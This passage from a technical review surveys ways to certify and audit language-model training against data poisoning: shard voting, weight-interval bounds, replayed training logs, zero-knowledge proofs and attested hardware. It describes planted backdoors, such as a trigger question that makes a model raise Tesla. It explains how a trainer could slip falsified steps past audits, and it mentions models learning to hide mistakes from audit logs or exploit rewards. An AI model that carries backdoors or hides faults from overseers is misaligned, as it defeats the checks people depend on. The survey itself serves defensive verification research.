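To speed things up, Ghitu and Wicker tried having the models vote on five tokens at a time. Later phrases were more robust than earlier ones because the models tended to fall back on stock refusals such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that information." Ghitu and Wicker think having little data per shard makes this tendency worse. Some of the agreement that earns a certificate may therefore come from models that have learned to give uninformative answers.

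They also tested an actual attack, poisoning about 10 per cent of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The vote reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons with a single model, in the worst case from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent. The certificate cannot explain this reduction, since that much poison would reach every shard. Shorter training may be part of the reason, because each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and the backdoor had less time to form. Comparing the vote with a single model trained for 250 steps would help to separate the effect of voting from that of shorter training.

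### Following every weight through training

A different family of certificates needs only one model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) applies bound propagation to the training process to calculate how far poisoning could have moved each weight. The method keeps an interval for every weight and updates it at each step, so that the intervals always contain every model the attacker could have produced.

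Suppose one particular example in a batch of 100 belongs to the attacker, and the developer clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1 for every weight. The attacker can then shift the batch's average gradient for each weight within a range of 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, a weight that started the step at a known value ends it somewhere in an interval 0.002 wide. The next step widens the interval by more than 0.002, because gradients depend on the current weights, so the clean examples' gradients are now uncertain too. After the last step, the method checks whether the model gives the same answer for every combination of weights in the intervals.

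The proof assumes that the attacker cannot affect the order of the data, the starting weights or the training settings. It also assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples in each batch, not in the whole dataset. Calculating the intervals usually makes training take less than twice as long. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the final layer of a network that detects abnormal retinal scans, using batches that included 3,000 images of a condition absent from its earlier training data. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 of those images had false labels.

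The main problem is that the bounds are loose. Each weight's interval allows for the poisoned examples that would move that weight furthest, although no single set of examples could move every weight that far at once. The bounds get looser as the network gets larger and training gets longer.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) compares the interval method with an exact calculation on a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, one of which could have a false label. The widths of the ten intervals added up to 339.7. An exact calculation of the furthest each weight could move gave 15.3, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds. The paper also compares the interval method with Levine and Feizi's voting method on handwritten digits. The voting method gave the stronger guarantee in every case, but training its 3,000 models took about 20 hours, while the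 intervals took a few seconds to calculate.

The newest work in this family is slower but more precise. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. They solved it for single-layer models with between 80 and 320 training examples. On a task with 100 examples, they could prove which attack was worst within an hour of computing only when there were at most five false labels. On these tasks, the earlier interval methods could not guarantee that the model would get even one test example right.

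Language models are a particularly bad fit for this approach. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that the intervals can become vacuous within a few training steps, especially when there are many possible answers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and trains for many thousands of steps. It also normally trains with multi-class cross-entropy loss, for which the 2024 study found the bounds especially loose.

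### Sharding by contractor

Voting is the more practical choice for the imagined coding assistant. If the company put all of each contractor's examples in a single shard, two malicious contractors could corrupt at most two models, which could not overturn a lead of five votes. With 20 shards, each model would learn from about 5,000 of the 100,000 examples, and a 13–7 vote would have a large enough lead. Voting might need only a few dozen contractors, whereas differential privacy would need thousands.

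The company could save computing time by holding the vote only for sensitive commands, such as any that touch the audit log. One model would do the ordinary work, and the 20 would decide whether to run each sensitive command. The certificate would then cover only that decision, given the session so far. It would not cover earlier steps, where a backdoored model could have misled the voters, for example by writing a false explanation into a file they later read.

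The bridging premise is that no more than two contractors are malicious and that nobody has tampered with the pretrained model. The company would also have to show that it trained the 20 models separately, each on its own shard. Even then, the certificate would cover only what the two contractors added. If honest data had taught all 20 models to hide their mistakes from the audit log, they would all vote to hide them.

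## Checking a training run by commitment and replay

Certificates based on voting or added noise hold only if the developer trained its models the way it says it did. An outsider could check this by repeating the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original. To check it with less computation, the developer first commits to a detailed record of the run that nobody can change afterwards. A verifier then repeats a few randomly chosen steps and compares the results with the record.

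### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash. If the file is short or predictable, people could guess its contents and test their guesses against the hash. To prevent this, the file's author adds a long random number, called a salt, to the file before hashing it.

A large training run produces many thousands of records, and a Merkle tree commits to all of them with one hash. Suppose a developer has four batches of training data, A, B, C and D:

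1. The developer hashes each batch, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*.
3. It hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get the root, and publishes the root.

To prove later that C was in the data, the developer hands over C, *d* and *ab*. The verifier hashes C to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *cd*, combines *ab* with *cd*, and checks that the result equals the published root. To substitute another batch for C, the developer would have to find one that produces the same root, which is as hard as finding two files with the same hash. The verifier never sees A, B or D. Doubling the number of batches adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one batch out of a million needs only 20 hashes.

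### Replaying random steps

Each training step takes the model's current state and a batch of data, and produces the next state. The state includes the weights, the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the position in the dataset and the settings of the random number generator. Without all of these, nobody can repeat the step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe an audit for a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model:

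1. Before training, the client and the provider commit to the training program, the starting weights and the data.
2. During training, the provider commits to a record of every step and saves the full state every few steps as a checkpoint.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the run by publishing the root of a Merkle tree of all the records.
4. Only then does a random draw choose the steps to check.
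5. For each chosen step, the verifier loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results with the record.

The draw has to come after the seal, because a provider who knew the chosen steps in advance could do only those honestly.

If the verifier checks each step with probability *p*, and *k* steps are false, the chance of checking at least one false step is

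1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| False steps | Caught when checking 1% of steps | Caught when checking 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A provider who cheats may need to falsify only one training step. The provider can then compute every later step honestly from the altered weights, and those steps will all pass the check. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens. Large training runs often use millions of tokens per step, so all 250 could fit into one step. A verifier who checked 1 per cent of steps would have a 1 per cent chance of catching that step, but a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one false step if the provider spread the documents over 250 steps. A backdoor planted in a single step might fade during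 later training, but the provider could choose one of the last steps.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching cheating by checking unusual steps more often, judging by the reported loss and the reported size of each weight update. Because the provider can falsify these reports, they are used only to choose which steps to check, and a step passes or fails on its replay. In three 200-step runs with a model of seven billion weights, the researchers quadrupled the step size in 15 steps in total, and nine of these were among the most unusual 15 per cent of steps. In three matching runs, they skipped the update in 15 steps, and only one of these was among the most unusual 15 per cent. On a smaller model, the method shortened the audit by 49 to 67 per cent when the cheating was a quadrupled step size, but lengthened it by 38 per cent when it was a skipped update. Xia and colleagues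 also used their knowledge of the planted cheats to decide how many steps to check, which a real verifier could not do.

Checking 1 per cent of the steps can take much more than 1 per cent of the work. If the provider saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier has to repeat about 50 earlier steps, on average, to reach the one it is checking. More frequent checkpoints reduce this work but take more storage.

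Sampling may be unnecessary for a small run. Fine-tuning the imagined coding assistant on 100,000 examples, 32 at a time, takes about 3,100 steps for one pass through the data. A verifier could repeat all of them for roughly the price of the fine-tuning and would catch even a single false step. Full replay becomes too expensive at the scale of pre-training.

### Proof-of-learning and the room that tolerance leaves

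*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) applied replay to neural network training, partly so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it. The owner keeps a log of checkpoints and the examples used between them. The verifier repeats the largest weight updates from each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged log will contain unusually large ones. A replay passes if its final weights are close enough to those in the log.

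The verifier has to allow some difference between the original run and the replay because computers round numbers, and the rounded result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem, and training involves a huge number of long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the slightly different result of the one before, so two honest runs drift apart.

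Rounding errors tend to point in different directions and partly cancel, but a dishonest trainer can use the full tolerance in the same direction at every step. If the tolerance is 1 per cent of a typical update, the trainer could move the weights as far as 100 full updates over 10,000 steps, unless ordinary training pulls them back. The tolerance can also hide which data the trainer used. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log can list the wrong examples and still pass if they produce almost the same updates as the real ones. This is especially damaging for a safety case, which would cite the log to show what data went into the model.

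In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that an earlier team's attacks on proof-of-learning either didn't work or were easy to block by checking shorter stretches of training. Their own attacks took far less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. Some exploited the tolerance, and others exploited the rule of checking the largest updates, which lets a cheat steer the verifier towards genuine updates. Choosing which steps to check at random after the seal removes the second weakness but not the first. To set a tight tolerance, a verifier would need to know how much honest runs should differ at each step, and nobody has a theory of training good enough to predict that. Fang and colleagues, several of whom had designed the original method, concluded that a provably robust version would have to wait for such a theory.

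### Testing for memorised data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) wanted to let a developer prove what data had produced a model, even to a verifier who suspects the developer would spend heavily on a forgery. They compute the starting weights and the order of the data from hashes of the data. If the developer changes one bit of one example, the whole order changes. This makes it very hard to design fake examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, because the developer can't know what the weights will be when training reaches those examples.

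They then use a side effect of training. A model predicts an example unusually well just after training on it, and partly forgets it later. For an example *d* and weights *W*, they measure

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*,

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the developer's account is true, memorisation of each batch should jump at the checkpoint immediately after it. Testing 1 per cent of the examples this way added about 1.3 per cent to the computation used for training. On GPT-2 small, the test detected segments in which the trainer had left out as little as 5 per cent of the declared data. It also caught invented checkpoints placed between two real ones.

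The test cannot detect added data, because the verifier does not know which extra examples to look for. Replay can detect it only if the verifier happens to repeat the segments that used it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so cannot find inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the developer does not know the data in advance and so cannot use it to set the training order.

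Other statistical checks can also miss cheating. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compared a submitted run's gradient statistics with those of a run the verifier had trained. When a cheat copied genuine statistics into a fabricated record, none of the statistical detectors could distinguish that record from one of honest training, and only replay exposed it. The networks tested had at most about 500,000 weights.

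### Making replay exact

If an honest replay matches the record bit for bit, the verifier needs no tolerance, and any difference proves a fault or a lie. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieves such exact replay across three types of Nvidia processor. The trainer computes at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results, and tells the verifier which way to round the close cases. The paper reports tests on an image classifier and on GPT-2, each with at most 117 million weights.

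Xia and colleagues require the verifier to use the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. Under those conditions, they reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Most of the extra time came from forcing the chip to add numbers in a fixed order. For a model with 7 billion weights, the complete recording system made each step 13 to 50 per cent slower, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

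In the largest demonstration, *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) carried out a complete pre-training run of a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using arithmetic that gives identical results on Nvidia processors, ordinary computer processors and Apple chips. They fixed the order of every sum, wrote a random number generator that behaves the same on every machine, and made the order of the data independent of the number of processors. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 steps on a single machine. When technical problems forced them to restart from earlier checkpoints, they confirmed that the repeated steps produced the same hashes.

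A single final hash proves that the model was trained as declared only once people have replayed every step, although Donaghy and colleagues write that it "definitively proves" this. They propose dividing the audit among many volunteers because the run took almost 28 days on 48 of Nvidia's H100 processors, equivalent to more than three and a half years on one. Until the volunteers finish, an unchecked step could be false. The method also requires full publication, which makes it unsuitable for companies that keep their data and weights secret.

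### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) perform the replay during training, on the trainer's own machines. A program called the attestor records each step, randomly selects steps to repeat, and signs the result. The outside verifier checks the finished record, or witness, without repeating any training. The trainer does not have to reveal its method, and the data needed for the replay is already in memory.

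For each step, the attestor records:

- a short summary, or sketch, of the weights before and after the step
- a hash of the optimiser's state before and after
- a hash of the data batch, and separate hashes of every short stretch of text in it
- a random draw that decides whether to repeat the step
- the result of the replay, if there was one

The attestor computes the draw from the entries above it, so the trainer cannot see the draw before committing to the step. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old record would break the chain. The attestor signs each record with a key it uses only once. The sketch at the end of one step must match the sketch at the start of the next, which stops the trainer from freely altering the model between steps.

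To make a sketch, the attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns. Suppose this reduces a row of 2,000 weights to 20 numbers, each a different weighted sum of the whole row. Liu and Sharma prove that, with probability 1, a cheat has to alter at least 21 weights in that row, choosing changes that cancel, to leave all 20 sums the same. They also trained a 100-million-weight model to behave differently on chosen texts while trying to keep its sketch the same. Comparing sketches detected every altered model.

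Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to two billion weights, repeating 1 per cent of the steps. For the largest model, which they split across two H100 processors, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The attestor caught substituted, added and missing data almost every time once the amounts reached the levels at which poisoning is known to work. The test by Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect the added data. However, Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly through training, which produces many false steps. An attack confined to one step would have about a 99 per cent chance of going undetected.

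A verifier can use the text hashes to check whether the run used a particular document. If the document's hashes appear in the witness, the document was in the data (an inclusion query). If they don't, the trainer did not declare it (an exclusion query), and the random replays limit how much undeclared data the trainer could have used. A company could use exclusion queries to show that a known poisoned web page was not in its data. But the hashes match only exact wording, so these queries would miss a rephrased copy. Liu and Sharma also make no claim about the run's initial weights, which could already contain whatever the verifier is looking for.

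### The theorem and the fast version

Liu and Sharma prove that if *k* steps are false, the verifier accepts the witness with probability at most *e*^*k*, where *e* is the greatest chance that any one false step goes undetected. Whenever the attestor repeats a step, it compares the optimiser's full state, which training on undeclared data will normally change. In that case *e* is about 0.99, and the bound gives the detection formula stated earlier.

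The theorem also has to cover a trainer who edits a few weights directly, and its guarantee in that case is extremely weak. During a replay, the attestor compares the sketches and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose the trainer changes 21 weights out of two billion in a way that leaves the sketch unchanged. To catch this, the attestor has to replay that step and also pick one of those 21 weights, and the chance of both is about one in ten billion. Even if the trainer made 100,000 such edits, the theorem would guarantee only a one in 100,000 chance of detection. Such small edits may not do much harm, but the theorem doesn't show this. The proof also treats numbers as exact, so its statement about sketches does not strictly apply to rounded arithmetic.

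A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes a secure attestor, one that runs exactly as written and keeps its signing keys secret. Liu and Sharma suggest a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, but the attestor in their fast version is an obfuscated program, with code scrambled to make it hard to understand or change, running on machines that the trainer controls. They assume that the trainer cannot alter the program, copy its code into another program or forge its behaviour. A trainer who managed any of these could sign a fictional record, and neither the sketches nor the random replays would reveal it. The figure of 1.19 comes from this fast version, so the theorem applies to the system behind that figure only if these assumptions hold.

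The evidence for that assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to forge a witness. It failed after eight hours. They say this was not a full security audit and do not claim the obfuscation is completely secure. The obfuscation may be good enough for their public leaderboard of research models, but in a safety case the possible cheater is a company with skilled engineers, months to work and a great deal of money at stake.

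Independent replay avoids this assumption because the verifier runs the training steps on its own machines, but the trainer then has to hand over its data and checkpoints, as in the audit by Xia and colleagues. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware are two ways to try to avoid both the assumption and the handover.

### What a perfect record establishes

A verifier that has repeated every step exactly and checked the starting weights knows which program and data produced the model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using training records to enforce rules on large training runs, since they would reveal the amount of computation, the kinds of data and the share of reinforcement learning. For the imagined coding assistant, these records could show that the company trained each of its 20 voting models on a separate shard, or that it added the noise that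 differential privacy requires.

A perfect record covers only one run. If the company trained the assistant with 1,000 random seeds and released the version it liked best, the record for that version would still be flawless. But the differential privacy bound applies to a single random draw, not to one chosen from 1,000. Choi and colleagues' method does not prevent this, because it lets the trainer add a number of its choice to the seed so that it can run several experiments. Taking the seed from a public random source after the company has committed to its data would help, provided the company can't secretly start again with a new commitment.

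The starting weights also need a record of how they were produced. Jia and colleagues proposed a "chain of trust", in which each model's record links to the record of the model it started from. Without this chain, even a perfect record of fine-tuning does not rule out a backdoor inherited from pre-training.

A complete chain would still not show that the model is aligned. If a provider openly commits to harmful data and then trains on it correctly, every step will match, so Xia and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantees. The steps will also match if nobody knows that the data is harmful.

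## Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware for training

A developer can publish a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical proof that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its data or weights. Anyone can check the proof in seconds, without trusting a checking program on the developer's machines, but producing it takes an enormous amount of extra computation. Attested hardware, a processor that signs a report of which program it is running, adds much less computation, but outsiders then have to trust the manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the chip.

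### From a training step to a set of equations

To prove a computation, the developer first writes it as equations, called constraints, between whole numbers. The numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. The developer multiplies decimals by a fixed scale to make them whole numbers, so with a scale of 1,000, 0.375 becomes 375. For a unit that computes 2*a* − 3*b*, the constraint is *c* = 2*a* − 3*b*, where *c* is the unit's output.

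A training step has three stages. The forward pass computes the model's output, the backward pass computes the gradient *g*, and the update changes each weight *w* by the rule

*w*_new = *w*_old − η*g*,

where η is the step size. The first two stages consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which give constraints of the same kind with many more terms.

The witness consists of all the intermediate values in the training step, including every gradient. The developer commits to the witness and then proves, without revealing it, that it satisfies every constraint. Checking the constraints one by one would take as long as the training step, so proof systems combine them and test the combination at random points.

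Ordinary training uses rounded floating-point numbers, but most current systems prove a whole-number version of the training step. Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so the verifier does not need the rounding tolerance that weakens replay. However, the developer has to release the model that the whole-number version produces. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report that their approximations raised perplexity, a measure of a language model's prediction error, by 2 to 3 per cent.

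### Sumcheck

Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding up its terms. Take a sum with only four terms, 3, 5, 2 and 7, which the prover claims add up to 17. The prover puts them at the corners of a square, using a formula that gives the right value at each corner:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + 2*x* − *y* + 3*xy*.

Here *f*(0, 0) = 3, *f*(1, 0) = 5, *f*(0, 1) = 2 and *f*(1, 1) = 7. The check then runs as follows:

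1. The prover adds *f*(*x*, 0) and *f*(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 7*x*.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this line at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 5 and 12, add up to 17. It then picks a random *x*, say 10, where the line gives 75.
3. The prover sends *f*(10, *y*), which is 23 + 29*y*. The verifier checks that its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, which are 23 and 52, add up to 75. It then picks a random *y*, say 4, where the line gives 139.
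4. The verifier checks against the commitment that *f*(10, 4) really is 139.

If the prover had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point. Unless the verifier happened to pick that point, the prover would have another false value to defend in the next round, and the final check would expose it. With matrix products the lines become curves, which can meet in a few points, but the verifier chooses from so many numbers that it is very unlikely to pick one of those points. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), now called VeriLoRA, describes a system with about 2²⁵⁴ numbers to choose from. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

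Step 4 needs a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover reveal the value of *f* at one point and prove that this value fits the committed data. In practice, the prover computes the verifier's random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far. This turns the conversation into a single file that anyone can check.

### Lookups

Exponentials and other nonlinear functions take too many additions and multiplications to express as constraints. Instead, the prover and verifier agree on a table of every valid input-output pair, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.

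As a simplified case, let the table contain the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let the computation use 2, 2 and 3. The verifier picks a random number β, and the prover shows that

1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3).

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the computation used it. If a cheating prover had used 5, the left side would contain 1/(β + 5), and no combination of table entries could match that except at a few unlucky values of β. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them.

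A single table for the exponential function would be far too large. Liao and colleagues split each input into five parts and use the rule e^(*a*+*b*) = e^*a* · e^*b*, so five tables of 65,536 entries each are enough.

### Different claims called proofs of training

Researchers use "proof of training" for several different claims. The most demanding is that the developer computed every update correctly. VeriLoRA proves this for one step of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Akgül and colleagues also combine the proofs of all the steps into a single certificate for the run, and checking that certificate takes less than a fifth of a second. *Kaizen*, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proves each step of ordinary training on a committed dataset.

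Other systems prove only that training followed certain rules. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey by the designers of ReplayAudit, reports that VeriDP proves that each step of DP-SGD, the standard form of differentially private training, clipped the gradients and added the declared noise. Developers have a motive to cheat because noise makes models worse. But clipping and noise do not guarantee privacy or limit poisoning unless each gradient depends on a single training record. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the trainer secretly trains a second model without noise, then forges gradients that pull the official model towards it. Each forged gradient can carry information from the whole dataset even after clipping, and a proof that covered only clipping and noise would not detect the forgery.

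*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can prove what score a finished model gets on an auditor's test. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, the developer commits to the model's weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts. "PoT" stands for "proof of training", but the proof leaves out the backward pass and the weight updates. It therefore shows nothing about how training went, and the work of proving does not grow with the length of training. A backdoored model could pass any test that lacks its trigger. The proof would still be useful in a safety case, because it would show that the developer had not prepared a special model for the test.

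*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that a model is close to the mathematically best one for its data. Tan and colleagues chose this mainly because a proof that the training steps were carried out correctly does not rule out a hand-picked random seed. Their approach requires a convex problem, in which the training error forms a single valley. If the valley curves upwards at a rate of at least *m* everywhere, a model at a point where the slope is *s* is at most *s*/*m* from the bottom. The error of a neural network has many valleys, so the approach does not carry over to language models.

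In the imagined coding assistant's safety case, the training record needs a proof that covers every update, starting from known weights. Anyone who cites a "zero-knowledge proof of training" in a safety case therefore has to state exactly what the proof covers.

The software must also implement the theorem correctly. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of zkLLM, which proves that a committed model produced a given output. That version did not tie the weights to the statement being proved, and proofs still passed after someone had changed the weights.

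### What the proofs cost

The published times are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different hardware and proved different things:

| System | What one proof covers | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
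| VeriDP | Clipping and noise for one example | 11 million weights | 0.3–8.5 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on a 512-token text | 13 billion weights | 41–131 seconds, main operations only |

The VeriLoRA times are for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, on one Nvidia A100 processor. Xia and colleagues put them at about a thousand times the duration of the training step, which may be too low. When they ran VeriLoRA on a model with seven billion weights, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step, depending on the length of the text. Checking the proof took well under a minute.

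One reason for the slowdown is that AI chips are built for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, while proofs that use elliptic curves need numbers about 256 bits long. Another is the size of the witness. Proving one step for a seven-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory in total, and this fits on a single chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

Even so, a company could feasibly prove a small fine-tuning run. If the coding assistant had seven billion weights and the company fine-tuned it with LoRA on 100,000 examples of 2,048 tokens each, one processor would need about 293 days at 253 seconds per proof. The company could prove different steps in parallel, so 100 processors could finish in three days.

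Proofs of private training are further from practical use. VaultGemma is about 90 times the size of VeriDP's largest network. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes an earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, which lets a developer prove that it followed DP-SGD without revealing the data. Such proofs take around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10, the small image task used to test the voting defences, according to Liang and colleagues.

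None of these methods is practical for verifying the pre-training of a frontier model. If a proof takes a thousand times the computation of the original training run, proving a $100 million run would cost about $100 billion.

### A blueprint for pre-training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose proving only small samples of a training run. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During training, the developer's processors hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. A device on the network cables, preferably one the auditor owns, hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it harder for the developer to invent a training run afterwards.

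The auditor later chooses a step and some of its values. The developer repeats the step and proves that those values follow from the committed ones. The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic the processors performed, so there is no need to substitute integer arithmetic. It requires an estimated 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model, and that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. Nobody has built the full system or measured its overhead. Most of the estimated increase comes from making the arithmetic exactly repeatable, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests with a seven-billion-weight model on eight processors.

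The 2 to 10 per cent overhead does not include producing the proofs. By the paper's figures, proving one full step, even with sampling inside the step, would keep 1,024 processors busy for about seven hours. Spending 1 per cent of the training run's processor time on proofs would therefore cover only about 13 full steps, though an auditor could ask for proofs of single layers instead. Within a step, the auditor checks 4,605 entries of each large matrix product, which is almost certain to reveal an error affecting 1 per cent of the entries but has less than a half per cent chance of catching one that affects one entry in a million. The low overhead therefore comes with the same weakness as random replay, since a cheat who changes very little will probably escape detection.

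The biggest technical uncertainty is the backward pass. Peigné and colleagues know of no zero-knowledge proof of a complete language model's backward pass in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their next target is a model with just one million weights, and they write that failure there would force them to redesign the protocol.

The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Several of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, so this limits where the method could be used.

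For alignment, the lack of reinforcement learning is the more serious gap. Developers shape much of a model's behavior after pre-training by having it attempt tasks and rewarding some of the results. During this stage, a model can also learn to exploit mistakes in the reward or hide faults from whoever grades it. A certificate that covers only pre-training can't show whether this has happened.

Extending the proof to reinforcement learning is difficult because the model generates its own training data. Peigné and colleagues propose that the developer commit to the random seeds for each attempt and prove that the committed model produced that attempt. The proof would also have to cover the reward, which may come from another trained model with its own training history. They suggest starting with maths and coding tasks, where a fixed rule decides the reward. An agent that browses websites or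 uses other companies' software would be harder to cover, because the verifier would need a trustworthy record of everything those outside systems sent back.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. It keeps a program and its data safe from other software on the machine, including the operating system. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside:

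1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip computes its hash.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the program's hash.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it has reviewed.

The random number prevents the machine's owner from reusing an old report. If the program also includes a hash of the finished weights in its report, the verifier knows which model the training produced.

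Attestation, like a zero-knowledge proof, can show that an output came from a given program and input, but not that the program reflects what people want. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions.

Training entirely inside a protected area of an ordinary processor is slow. Ge and colleagues found it 8 to 9 times slower on language tasks than the same private training on a graphics processor. The newest platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, support full protection across both types of processor. The older H100 supports it with substantial delays, and the A100 does not support it.

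Ge and colleagues therefore let unprotected graphics processors compute and clip the gradients, while the protected area holds the weights, generates the noise and repeats randomly chosen calculations to check them. This added only 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the time private training takes. The two kinds of processor round numbers differently, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. It keeps a running total of these differences on the steps it checks, and stops accepting them once the total exceeds a limit. This restricts the attack that weakened proof-of-learning, in which someone pushes the weights slightly in the same direction at every step.

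The system reliably catches frequent cheating, but not rare cheating. Ge and colleagues set their threshold at 50 false steps, less than 1 per cent of the steps on language tasks, because cheaters in their experiments gained little from fewer. Those cheaters wanted a more accurate model, so the threshold gives little assurance against a backdoor planted in a single step.

Physical access is a more basic problem. The processors encrypt data before sending it to memory, but many encrypt a given value at a given address the same way every time. In attacks published since 2025, researchers have attached inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory and used repeated patterns in the encrypted traffic to recover secrets, including signing keys. Anyone with such a key can forge a report that a program ran.

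Chip manufacturers generally exclude attacks of this kind from their security promises. That is reasonable when a bank rents a machine in a guarded data centre and mainly worries about other software running on it, but less so when the developer under examination owns the machine.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the still harder case of two rival governments checking each other's AI work. Cankaya doubts that either government would trust commercial manufacturers to resist a foreign government or their own, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will have to watch the equipment. The main plan is to repeat a sample of the computations in isolated rooms on several independently made machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" until they mature. For a company's safety case, a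 simpler arrangement might be enough, such as an independent data centre that runs the attested training and controls physical access to the machines.

### Elliptic curves, hashes and the December findings

Zero-knowledge proofs depend on certain mathematical problems being hard, rather than on a secret key inside a chip. VeriLoRA's commitments use elliptic curves, which are sets of points that can be added together. Multiplying a point *G* by a large number *n* is easy. Working out *n* from *G* and the result is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a practical way to solve it on well-chosen curves.

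A commitment to two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, is the point *w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂, where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are fixed public points. If a dishonest prover discovered that *G*₂ = 5*G*₁, the weights (5, 0) and (0, 1) would give the same commitment. The prover could then switch between them, which would make the proof worthless even if the sumcheck were sound.

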